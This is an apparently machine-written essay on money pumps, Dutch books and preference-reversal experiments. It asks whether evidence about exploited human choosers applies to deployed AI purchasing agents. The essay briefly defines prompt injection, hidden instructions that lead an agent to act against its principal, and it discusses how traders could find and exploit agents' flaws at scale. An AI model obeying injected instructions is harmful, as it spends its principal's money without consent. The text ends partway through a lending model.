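# Does evidence about exploited human choosers carry over to deployed AI agents?

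## How inconsistent choices can cost money, and what would have to carry over to AI agents

In economics and decision theory, a chooser is coherent when its choices are consistent with some utility function, meaning that one could give every option a number such that the chooser always takes the option with the higher number. Stated probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with some probability distribution. Either kind of incoherence can cost money, because a trader who knows the chooser's preferences or odds can put together deals that each look acceptable but add up to a loss. Economists have measured how often people can be exploited this way and whether losing money makes them more consistent. AI agents now buy, sell, bet and negotiate for people and firms, and it isn't obvious that the findings about people apply to them.

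### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a series of trades that a chooser accepts one at a time, ending up with what they started with but less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher title costs him only $500 in salary. But he prefers C to A, because the pay gap is then $1,000.

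He starts with contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and he accepts. He then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and has lost $60. He still prefers C to A, so the dean can begin again. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

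The pump works only if the fee is small enough that the candidate still wants each swap after paying it, and only if he decides on the swaps one by one. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, treats the second condition as central. A chooser who considered the three swaps as a package would see that it was paying $60 for nothing. A software agent that handled each offer in a new session, with no record of the last one, would be deciding on the swaps one by one. Knowing that more offers are coming protects the candidate if the dean gives up after a refusal, but Rabinowicz describes a pump that works even on a chooser with foresight when the trader keeps repeating the offer that the chooser turned down.

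Economists look for preference cycles in shoppers' purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example with three goods. At one set of prices, a consumer pays 11 for a basket when a second basket would have cost 8. At another set of prices, the same consumer pays 9 for the second basket when the first would have cost 7. The first purchase suggests that the consumer prefers the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite. An arbitrageur (a trader who profits from price differences without taking a risk) could have bought the first basket at 7 and sold it to this consumer at 11, then bought the second at 8 and sold it at 9. The potential gain of 5 on the 20 that the consumer spent measures how inconsistent the purchases are, but it doesn't mean that anyone collected the money.

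The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the chooser's stated odds but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent who assigns a probability of 0.51 to an event happening and also 0.51 to it not happening. At those odds, 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one pays out, so the agent loses 2 cents. If the two probabilities were 0.49 each, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets from the agent for 98 cents and collect $1.

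The result is general. Any set of betting odds that breaks the laws of probability allows some Dutch book, and Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955 that, with suitable limits on the bets, odds that obey those laws allow none. (The largest gain per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee in this way is the arbitrage profit, a quantity that researchers also compute for AI models.)

Both constructions show that a loss is possible, not that it will happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an incoherent agent may never meet a clever bookmaker. An agent that does meet one can decline to bet, and if the bookmaker took the other side of the same bets, the agent would be sure to gain. The loss is hard to avoid when the agent must quote odds and accept bets at them while a profit-seeking opponent chooses which side to take. A program that must post buying and selling prices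 all day is close to that position, unlike a shopper who can close the browser. Philosophers dispute whether these arguments show that a rational chooser must be coherent, but the loss is possible either way.

### What "exploited" can mean

People use "exploited" for at least three sorts of loss, but only the sort just described, a sure loss caused by incoherence, bears directly on whether a chooser is coherent. Its distinguishing feature is that the trader needs no better information than the chooser has. Rabinowicz notes that even a fully rational agent can lose to someone who knows more, so Gustafsson requires that the victim of a money pump know the whole set-up in advance. If the dean had sold the candidate a post in a department that he secretly planned to close, the candidate could have lost money even with coherent preferences.

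Losing money through inconsistent choices is different from striking a bad bargain, which a coherent agent can do because it is ignorant, negotiates poorly or has bad instructions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) includes some clear cases of bad bargains. The company let Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees, with no human approval of any deal, and ran the market four times in parallel with different mixes of models. In one run, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another, an agent based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The owner received $27 less, though there was no cycle of trades and no inconsistent odds. Elsewhere in the experiment, an agent relying on an intake interview of less than ten minutes bought an employee the exact snowboard he already owned.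 That mistake looks like the result of missing information, and nothing about it suggests inconsistent preferences.

Or suppose a principal (the person or firm an agent acts for, who bears its losses) sends an agent to buy a bike for no more than $100, and the agent always accepts the first offer under the limit. Its choices may be coherent, since they fit a utility function that ranks any bike now above any bike later and gives no weight to money saved. A trader could not take its money by leading it through a cycle of trades. The principal still overpays on nearly every purchase, because that utility function is not the principal's own. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that delegating a choice to a model also gives authority to the model's preferences, which the principal may never have observed.

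Fraud makes up the rest. A merchant who takes payment and ships nothing robs the buyer whether or not the buyer's choices are consistent. Agents are also exposed to a kind of fraud called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent takes an action its principal never wanted. Payment companies already have tests for fraud and error. According to Fortune (2026), Visa will ask the same two questions about a disputed agent purchase as about any other: whether the consumer really intended to buy, and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. A money pump would pass both tests, because the candidate meant to make each swap and the dean delivered each contract.

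The three can look alike to the principal, who sees only an overpriced purchase. Telling them apart requires varying the offer and watching what the agent does. If it chooses product X over Y on one menu and Y over X on another that differs only in its labels, then no ranking of the two products fits its choices, and a seller who controls the menu could in principle charge it for swapping in both directions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that the models it tested responded to the economic content of the options much like textbook rational agents, but that their choices could also shift with features of the menu that had no economic meaning.

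### From a flaw to coherence

When a chooser is incoherent in a way that could cost it money, five things have to happen in sequence for the losses to make it more coherent.

1. **Flaw.** The incoherence exists over things that the chooser actually trades.
2. **Discovery.** Someone on the other side of a trade, bet or negotiation (the counterparty) finds it.
3. **Profit.** Exploiting it earns more than it costs to find the flaw and stage the trades.
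4. **Notice.** The chooser, or someone responsible for it, notices the loss.
5. **Response.** The answer to the loss is greater coherence, as opposed to a safeguard or withdrawal from trade.

Exploitation pressure is the tendency of choosers, or whole populations of them, to become more coherent because of losses to others. A chooser may learn from its losses, someone may repair it, or incoherent choosers may lose market share as their money or customers go to coherent ones. Even a large flaw creates no pressure if it doesn't lead to losses, or if the losses lead to none of these changes.

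Somebody has to look for a preference cycle to discover it, and there is some sign that sellers have begun looking. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 39% of senior marketing leaders said they had tailored product information, pricing or offers to decisions made by machines. Most of this tailoring is probably ordinary salesmanship, such as listing a product's dimensions where a program can read them, and the survey doesn't show that anyone has found a preference cycle. But a seller who experiments with offers to see which ones agents accept is in a good position to find one.

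Profit depends on the stakes. The bookmaker's 2 cents on a $1 ticket would hardly be worth the effort, but the same odds on $100,000 tickets would yield $2,000. Digiday reports eMarketer's forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026. That is a small market in which to look for flaws to exploit if agents rarely have them, but it may be large enough if flaws are common.

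People can lose real money without noticing. After Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the balanced midpoint. Deals made by the stronger model averaged 4.05, and those made by the weaker one averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented once by each model in the two mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with the weaker model. The losses here came from bad bargains, so they aren't evidence about coherence, but a money pump that took small fees over many purchases could be just as hard for a principal to notice.

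The last part is the response, which can stop losses without making the chooser more coherent. If the candidate's bank had applied a safeguard, such as capping his payments to the dean at $20, he would have lost $20 instead of $60, but his preferences would have stayed the same. Such safeguards are standard in agent payments. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) lists spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements that users would be able to set. Withdrawal also leaves coherence unchanged. A principal who stops using an agent for purchases, or a firm that takes its trading program offline, loses no more money, but the agent or program is no more consistent than before. Even a patch, meaning a change by the developer or deployer that stops a known way of extracting money, may not make the chooser coherent. A rule that forbids swapping these three contracts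 in a circle does not prevent a cycle over three other options.

### Deployed agents and four differences from people

*Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, in The Straits Times, defines AI agents as programs that go beyond answering questions and complete tasks with several steps for the user, such as finding a product, comparing prices at different shops and buying it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test for the 30 products it catalogued. An agent had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the world through software tools, cope with vague instructions across different tasks, and be publicly available. These criteria exclude single-purpose programs, such as a bot that trades on one exchange, even though they can also lose money to an exploiter.

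Such an agent usually has several layers. A language model produces the choices, other software connects the model to browsers, shops and payment cards, and a user or firm supplies the instructions. Different companies often control different layers.

By the autumn of 2026 such products were on sale to consumers. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can shop from start to finish with a card the user has authorised, and Meta's Muse has passed 10 million downloads. But DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

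Delegation by itself changes the chain, because the program that makes the choice is not the party that pays for it. A person who discovers that he has paid $60 for his own contract has a reason to choose differently next time. When an agent does the same, the loss falls on the principal, and it changes the agent's choices only if someone passes the information back and acts on it. People who hire human brokers face a version of this problem too. Four further differences are specific to AI agents:

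- Copies of a model, that is, instances of one version running at the same time for different principals, share the same flaws, which bears on profit because a trader can use one discovery against many principals.
- Anyone with access to a model can search for its flaws at scale by running it through thousands of invented offers, which bears on discovery.
- Developers can patch a flaw in every copy of a model, which bears on the response.
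- AI counterparties may spot a flaw faster than a human trader would, which bears on discovery in the middle of a live negotiation.

There is already some evidence that agents share flaws. Almost all the products in the Index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a shared base model or a shared prompt as a source of correlated blind spots. In a forecasting test, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that language models' choices were substantially more alike than people's, even when nothing rewarded agreement. However, a trader could run the same pump on every copy only if the copies shared a preference cycle, and correlated forecasting errors don't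 show that they do.

Both sellers and developers can search for an agent's flaws at scale. Anthropic could run the same market four times with the same people and goods because its agents carried nothing from one run to the next, and a developer can use repeated runs like these to look for flaws before a seller does. Whether the developer can then fix them depends on who controls the faulty layer. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms, such as HubSpot's Breeze, as joint products in which the platform cannot foresee every way a customer will use the agent and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

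## What experiments and market records show about human choosers

Since the 1980s, economists have run experiments in which they traded against people with inconsistent preferences and took real money from them. The experimenters already knew what the inconsistency was and which trades would exploit it, so the results are good evidence on whether people notice and respond to a loss, but poor evidence on whether anyone outside a laboratory would bother to look for the flaw. Records of grocery purchases, gym memberships and share trading come from ordinary life, but a person with consistent preferences could also suffer many of the losses they show.

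### Preference reversals

These experimenters exploited preference reversal, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a pair of bets that several experiments used. The safer bet offers 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance in 36 of losing $1. The long shot offers 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose to play the safer bet but ask for more money to give up the long shot.

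Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. A trader can sell them the long shot for $5, exchange it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for $3. The person now has no bet and $2 less. As with the dean's contracts, each step agrees with something the person said they wanted.

The experiment works only if people state honest prices. Experimenters usually ask for the lowest price at which a person would sell a bet, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise they keep the bet and play it. Someone who would accept $3 but asks for $5 will miss an offer of $4, so exaggerating can only hurt them.

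The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported the pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In their experiment with real payoffs, according to Braga, people chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and made the opposite reversal in only 5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. Economists doubted that it would persist under proper incentives. In 1979, Grether and Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics", but the more common reversal still made up 26% of responses with money at stake, compared with 29% without.

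A preference reversal is incoherent, because someone who prices a bet at $5 is claiming to prefer the bet to any smaller sum. But it needn't mean that the person's preferences run in a circle. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested this by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. For about half of the reversals, the sum fell between the person's two prices. Only 10% of those cases involved circular choices. In almost two thirds of them, people had priced the long shot above the fixed sum but chose the sum over the long shot. Their choices were mostly consistent with each other, but not with their price for the long shot. A trader would earn nothing by offering such people only swaps, because the money pump requires them to quote prices as well as accept swaps.

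Some reversals may also be random errors. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed data from earlier experiments and concluded that incentives make people's prices and choices agree better. When people had a reason to state their true prices, a model with stable preferences and random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. This suggests that people are more consistent than the early papers implied. The difference matters to a trader, who can exploit a stable pattern repeatedly but can exploit a random error only if the person makes it at the right moment.

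### Small stakes and tired subjects

The early experiments may reveal little about serious decisions, partly because inconsistency cost subjects almost nothing. Harrison, an economist who reanalysed the experiments in 1994, calculated that inconsistent answers in his own replication of Grether and Plott cost subjects about 0.6 cents per decision, because each decision had only a 1 in 18 chance of counting. When a decision did count, the cost was about 12 cents, on bets worth between $1.67 and $3.85. Few people would think hard to save that much. Braga objects that these figures are minimum estimates, because nobody can observe the price at which a person would be indifferent. If the long shot was worth much less to subjects than their price for the safer bet, the real cost could be several times higher.

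Harrison also found that reversals fell from 45% of choices to 10% when he made the safer bet worth $1 more than the long shot. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people will both choose a clearly better bet and price it higher, even if their pricing method is as faulty as before.

Other researchers suspected that boredom caused the reversals. In most experiments the two bets in each pair had almost the same average value, and Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel thought in 1982 that subjects might stop caring about the difference. Widening the gap reduced reversals, but not by a statistically significant amount. In the same year Reilly told subjects the average value of each bet, which did reduce reversals significantly, though they remained common. So boredom and the effort of doing arithmetic probably explain some of the reversals, but not all. A program doesn't get bored, and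 it can calculate an average value with very little computation, so an explanation that relied on boredom or effort would not carry over to it.

The best evidence that stakes matter comes from Bohm, a Swedish economist who replaced the bets with things people wanted. In one study, 26 students who had signed up as possible buyers chose between two old cars, a Volvo and an Opel, and then made binding bids for each. Nobody bid more for the car they hadn't chosen, although four people bid the same for both. In a second study, he offered claims to 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months or 1,200 in fifteen months. When the claims were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of the people who chose the earlier payment priced the later one higher. When the claims were real and the subjects were finance students, 15% did. Braga isn't persuaded by the car study, with good reason. It is a stretch to treat an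 Opel with a nice radio as a long-shot bet, and the students had five days to think about a single pair. The payment study is harder to dismiss, but the group with real money was small and financially trained, so the choice of subjects may explain its consistency as well as the stakes.

### What people did when they lost money

Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript of an interview, held after one of the early experiments, that gives a good idea of what it is like to be pumped. In it, Lichtenstein questions a student who had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over a bet with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. Both bets were worth about 385 points on average, but the student priced the one he preferred at 400 points and the long shot, in his last answer, at 550.

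Lichtenstein then led him through the cycle of trades. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the bet he preferred, and bought that bet back for 401. He saw at once that he was losing, and he was 149 points down when she stopped. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent and said he might change something. But he would not have been happier playing the long shot, and he didn't think it was worth only 399 points to him, the highest price that would have made his answers consistent. No real money was at stake, and he could leave the interview with his preferences unchanged.

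Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, made the losses real. As Braga describes the design, each subject started with $7, chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then did both tasks again. In some groups, before this second run, the experimenter put every subject through one cycle of trades for each pair on which they had reversed. The subjects didn't know these cycles were coming, only that the experimenter could make any trade with them that agreed with their answers.

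| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average size, first run | Average size, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Money pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third among the people who lost money and by about a ninth among the others. Braga concludes, probably correctly, that exploitation made people less inconsistent. But the pumped groups began with more reversals than the other groups and ended with nearly the same number, so some of the fall could be a return to the average. The dollar amounts are stronger evidence. The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is also what the subject loses in one cycle of trades. Multiplying the number of reversals by their size suggests that the money a trader could take from each person fell by roughly 64% in the pumped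 groups and 37% in the others. Even so, after losing money once on each faulty pair, people still reversed on more than one pair in six.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) got a much stronger result with an experiment that kept only the money pump. Their subjects played no bets and faced no random offers. They looked at one pair of bets at a time, said which they preferred and gave a fair price for each, knowing they would have to make any trade that matched their answers. If the answers conflicted, the experimenter used such trades to take their money, then asked about the same pair again until their answers were consistent. According to Braga, 29 of the 83 subjects reversed on the first pair, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of losses to stop. Only five reversed on the second pair and none on the third.

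The subjects had to become consistent on the first pair because the experimenter wouldn't move on until they did. The more informative findings are that this took little money and that the lesson lasted for the next two pairs. The result depends on people learning from their own losses, and the conditions for that were nearly ideal. The loss came within minutes, its cause was obvious, and the same person answered the next question. The subjects also couldn't refuse a trade, so they could stop losing only by becoming consistent. An agent that began each pair in a new session, with no memory of the last, would be like a subject facing the first pair every time, unless its principal or developer passed the lesson on.

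### Whether the lesson spreads

Chu and Chu's subjects applied the lesson to very similar bets in the same setting. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, asked whether it would also spread to choices where nobody was exploiting them. Shogren, Stamland and colleagues describe the experiment in *Valuing Pathogenic Risk*. Subjects made two sets of decisions over 15 rounds, one in a simulated market and one outside it. In the baseline, nobody exploited reversals in either setting, and the reversal rate stayed at about 33% throughout. In the other treatments, a computer exploited every reversal in the market setting after the fifth round, but none in the other setting.

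Reversals fell in both settings. In the setting where reversals cost nothing, the rate was about 20% after 11 rounds and 10% after 15. The decline took more rounds than in Chu and Chu's experiment, but it extended to decisions that no trader had exploited. The effect was also strong when the unexploited choices involved only hypothetical money, and weaker when they involved hypothetical environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear.

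Shogren and colleagues found that people became consistent by changing their prices rather than their choices. Mostly, they lowered their price for the long shot, which fits what Tversky and colleagues had found about where the error lay. People whose prices now agree with their choices are more coherent, but they may have learned something narrower than consistency. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren. People who had been through a money pump, real or hypothetical, also put lower prices on unlikely prizes outside the usual pairs of bets. Someone who had only learned "don't pay much for long shots" would do the same, and that rule gives no protection against a money pump that exploits a different flaw.

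In the later experiment, explaining money pumps with made-up examples also had similar effects to taking people's money. If that's right, the subjects needed to understand how the trades fit together, and losing money was one way to learn this.

It is doubtful that any of this happens outside a laboratory. Loomes and colleagues point out that ordinary people encounter open money pumping almost only in confidence tricks, and that they probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. These rules protect people without making their preferences more consistent.

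### Learning from ordinary market prices

Most people take part in markets as buyers and sellers who see a price and find out whether they have traded. Loomes and colleagues tested in an experiment whether repeated markets of this kind also remove inconsistencies, without anyone exploiting individual subjects. They studied preference reversals and the tendency to demand more for giving up a good than one would pay to get it. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not decrease.

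People learn less from their errors in a market than from a money pump, because most market errors cost them nothing. Suppose a ticket is worth £5 to a buyer, but she bids £8 in an auction where someone else's bid sets the price that winners pay. If the price is £6, she buys the ticket, regrets it and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £10, she doesn't get the ticket, and if it is £4, she gets it and is pleased. In those two cases, she has no way of finding out that her bid was too high. Chu and Chu's subjects, by contrast, lost money every time their choices were inconsistent.

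Bidders who are unsure what something is worth to them tend to move their bids towards the last price they saw, which can be mistaken for learning. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect. They cite ten-person auctions for coffee mugs in which the price was either the second-highest or the ninth-highest bid. With repetition, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed when the second-highest bid set the price and widened when the ninth-highest did. If people had been discovering their true values, the format shouldn't have mattered. An AI agent that took recent prices as a cue could likewise appear to become more consistent.

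### Experience and expertise

The best-known evidence that ordinary trading changes people is List (2003), *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, which studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. At a sports card show, List gave each participant one of two pieces of sports memorabilia at random and offered to exchange it for the other. About half should therefore have wanted to swap. Professional dealers swapped a little under half of the time, and ordinary visitors less than a quarter. Loomes and colleagues cite his finding that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest for the people who had traded most.

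People who hate to part with things are unlikely to become dealers, so dealers might differ from other people for reasons unrelated to experience. List tested for this and concluded that experience itself played a significant part. His result therefore depends on people learning over months or years of trading. The test made it less likely that existing differences between people also contributed, but it probably couldn't rule this out.

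The endowment effect is a form of incoherence, because no single ranking of two objects fits the choices of someone who always prefers the one they hold. But a money pump only works on someone who accepts swaps, and this person turns them down. Reluctant traders instead lose the benefit of exchanges they should have made. Experience made List's traders both more consistent and more willing to trade.

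Expertise does not reliably make people less biased either. Loomes and colleagues mention that List had earlier found professional sports card dealers making a different mistake: valuing a set of cards less than part of the same set. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) compared futures and options traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with university students and found a bias that was stronger in the traders.

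In each of nine rounds, participants decided how much of a fixed sum to bet on a lottery. They lost the stake two times out of three and otherwise gained two and a half times the stake, so every dollar bet earned about 17 cents on average. Some participants saw the result after each round and could then change their bet. Others had to fix their bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. People who dislike losses and judge each round separately will bet less when they see every loss, and both groups did. The students bet about 51% of their money when they saw every result and about 62% when they saw only combined results, while the traders bet 45% and 75%.

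The lottery was the same in both versions, so the traders' willingness to bet depended heavily on how the experimenters presented it. That is evidence against a stable preference over the bets, but no one took part in both versions, so the result comes from comparing different people. Cautious bettors gave up gains, but there was no cycle of trades for anyone to exploit. The result also counts against the idea that markets will have trained professionals out of such habits. Traders have no reason to lose a bias that costs them nothing visible at work or even helps them there.

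### How inconsistent are people's purchases?

Outside the laboratory, clear cases of money pumping are hard to find. The person who opened the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* had looked for several months without finding a convincing one. Contributors suggested examples such as casinos and payday loans, but most of these turned out not to be money pumps. A gambler, for instance, may be paying for the fun of gambling. Contributors also suggested reasons why cases are scarce, including that the gains are too small to be worth a trader's time and that victims catch on or run out of money. These are only informed guesses, but they agree with Loomes and colleagues' remark about confidence tricks.

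Researchers can still measure how much a trader could have taken, starting with a revealed-preference test. If a household buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, economists infer that it likes the first at least as much as the second. Linking these comparisons across many purchases produces a ranking. The household fails the test if the ranking puts basket A at least as high as basket B, but the household once bought B when A was strictly cheaper. Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases passes the test exactly when it could have come from maximizing some utility function in which more is better.

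Passing or failing doesn't indicate how serious the inconsistency is, since a household that fails by one cent fails all the same. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed to measure it in money. Suppose that a household's purchases form a cycle of baskets x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, bought at prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Then the index is

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ]

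where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. Each term on top is the amount by which the basket that the household bought cost more than the next basket in the cycle, at the prices of that day. The bottom is what the household spent on all of them. In the three-good example given earlier, the top is 3 + 2 = 5, the bottom is 20, and the index is 25%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of supermarket records from 494 American households. About four in five households failed the consistency test at least once, but the index was typically only around 6% of spending. That is $12 on two baskets costing $100 each, and to collect it a trader would have had to buy the right groceries at the right prices and persuade the household to take them. Some failures may not reflect inconsistent preferences. A family that stocks up during a sale or has guests for a month can fail the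 test because its needs changed between purchases.

If tastes stayed the same, these records do show incoherence, but they don't show that anyone exploited it. Small stakes and large differences between people protected the households. A trader who worked out one family's cycle could hardly have used the same baskets on the family next door, and would have had to work out a new cycle to gain another $12. If copies of a model shared the same cycle, they would lack the protection that differences gave the households.

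### Costly mistakes in gyms and stock markets

Firms have made far more money from people's mistakes than anyone is known to have made from people's preference cycles. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members on a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went about 4.3 times. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. On average, they gave up savings of $600 over their membership.

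A member who expects to go to the gym twice as often as he will can have coherent preferences and still choose the wrong contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence about future self-control is a likely explanation. That would involve an inconsistency over time, because the member wants something when he signs up that he no longer wants when he decides whether to exercise. Either way, the gym only offers a contract and doesn't lead anyone through a cycle of trades.

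Monthly contracts renewed automatically until the member cancelled, and members typically cancelled more than two months after their last visit. People on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people on annual contracts, which ended unless the member renewed them. These losses depended on inertia. A program could check its principal's attendance every month and cancel on time, but only if someone had thought to assign it that task.

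Barber, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?*, found losses on a much larger scale in Taiwan. They had the complete trading records of every investor in the country's stock market from 1995 to 1999. Trading reduced individual investors' combined returns by 3.8 percentage points a year, a loss equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions such as funds and foreign firms gained 1.5 percentage points a year.

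Much of what individuals lost went to commissions and transaction taxes, which they would have owed even with consistent preferences. Nearly all of their losses on the trades themselves came from aggressive orders, which are priced to go through at once instead of waiting for someone to accept them. An investor who wrongly believes she knows something about a share will place such orders and lose to someone who knows more. Her odds may still obey every law of probability, so the records show very expensive mistakes but not a Dutch book.

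The Taiwanese trading records do show how weakly people can respond to losses they aren't forced to face. An individual investor could have stopped trading on any day and saved most of the cost. Yet individuals as a group kept losing, since a rising market can hide the cost of trading, investors can blame a poor year on bad luck, and new investors can replace those who give up. Chu and Chu's subjects corrected themselves in fewer than two rounds on average, but they had an experimenter in front of them taking their money for a reason they could see.

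## Economic theory of when markets punish incoherent choosers

Economists often argue that people who fall for money pumps can't matter much. Laibson's (2018) lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, separate two versions of this argument. In one, the pumps bankrupt incoherent people, who then play little part in the economy. In the other, we rarely see such trades, so the preferences that would allow them must also be rare. Both versions have gaps, which tend to be wider for AI agents because they trade with somebody else's money.

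### Competition between traders can stop a money pump

Laibson's example is a consumer he calls Naif, who has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any given day she gives each later day half the weight of the present one. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats, her satisfaction with a plan is

today: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

tomorrow: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Today she cares equally about the second and third days, but tomorrow she will care twice as much about the second. She doesn't foresee this change.

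A trader with no rivals can use it against her. He offers to swap her food for 2.91 units today and 1.46 on each of the next two days, which she values exactly as much as what she has. She accepts and eats the first day's food. On the second day he offers 1.84 units that day and 0.92 the next in exchange for her remaining two portions of 1.46, and she accepts again. She ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less on every day than she started with, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit.

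When several traders compete for her business, they offer better terms. She now exchanges her 3, 2 and 1 for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and on the second day trades back to 3, 2 and 1, so she loses nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive equilibrium, where every market clears at prices no single trader controls, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she began with. This holds whatever consumers believe about how they will behave later, but their preferences must be time-separable, which means roughly that what someone eats on one day doesn't change the value of eating on another.

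Because this protection spares Naif any loss, it also removes the pressure to revise her preferences, which are as inconsistent after the trades as before. So if AI agents in a competitive market are rarely exploited by money pumps, that is only weak evidence that they are coherent.

The theorem also leaves out some kinds of incoherence. Naif ranks plans consistently on each day, and only the rankings from different days conflict. The job candidate's preferences over the dean's three contracts were circular at a single moment. Rival deans might still have helped him by undercutting the $20 fee until it barely covered the cost of the paperwork. But he would never have stopped wanting to trade, so it is hard to see what prices would have brought the market into equilibrium. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* lists the lack of any competitive equilibrium among the problems that changing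 tastes can cause.

Trading costs also weaken the protection. If Naif had paid a small fee on each swap, she would have finished her otherwise harmless circle of trades with less food. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that Dutch books become plausible once trading is costly, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. An AI agent that begins each session with no record of the last could easily be wrong in this way, because it has no particular reason to expect that a later session, with a differently worded menu, will undo the purchase it is about to make.

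The most important assumption for AI agents is that traders compete for each deal. Laibson illustrates it with a man who believes eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. In an ordinary market, he pays the same price as everyone else. If he believes only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, he pays far more. An agent that collects offers from fifty shops is in the first situation. An agent that bargains with one seller, or picks from a menu arranged by one platform, is closer to the second, even if it could have approached many other sellers.

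### Competition can return the profits and still leave buyers worse off

A market with no Dutch books can still make people worse off by their own standards. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for three successive days, and competitive trading again takes her to 3, 2 and 1. She loses no food overall, since the total is 6 both times, but by her preferences on any of the three days, she would have been better off not trading.

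Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, address the safety-in-markets argument with a model of lending. A consumer borrows an amount c and repays q at one date and r at a later date. When she signs, she gives both repayments equal weight. When the first comes due, she gives the later one only a fraction β of that weight, and this temptation is stronger than she expected when she signed.

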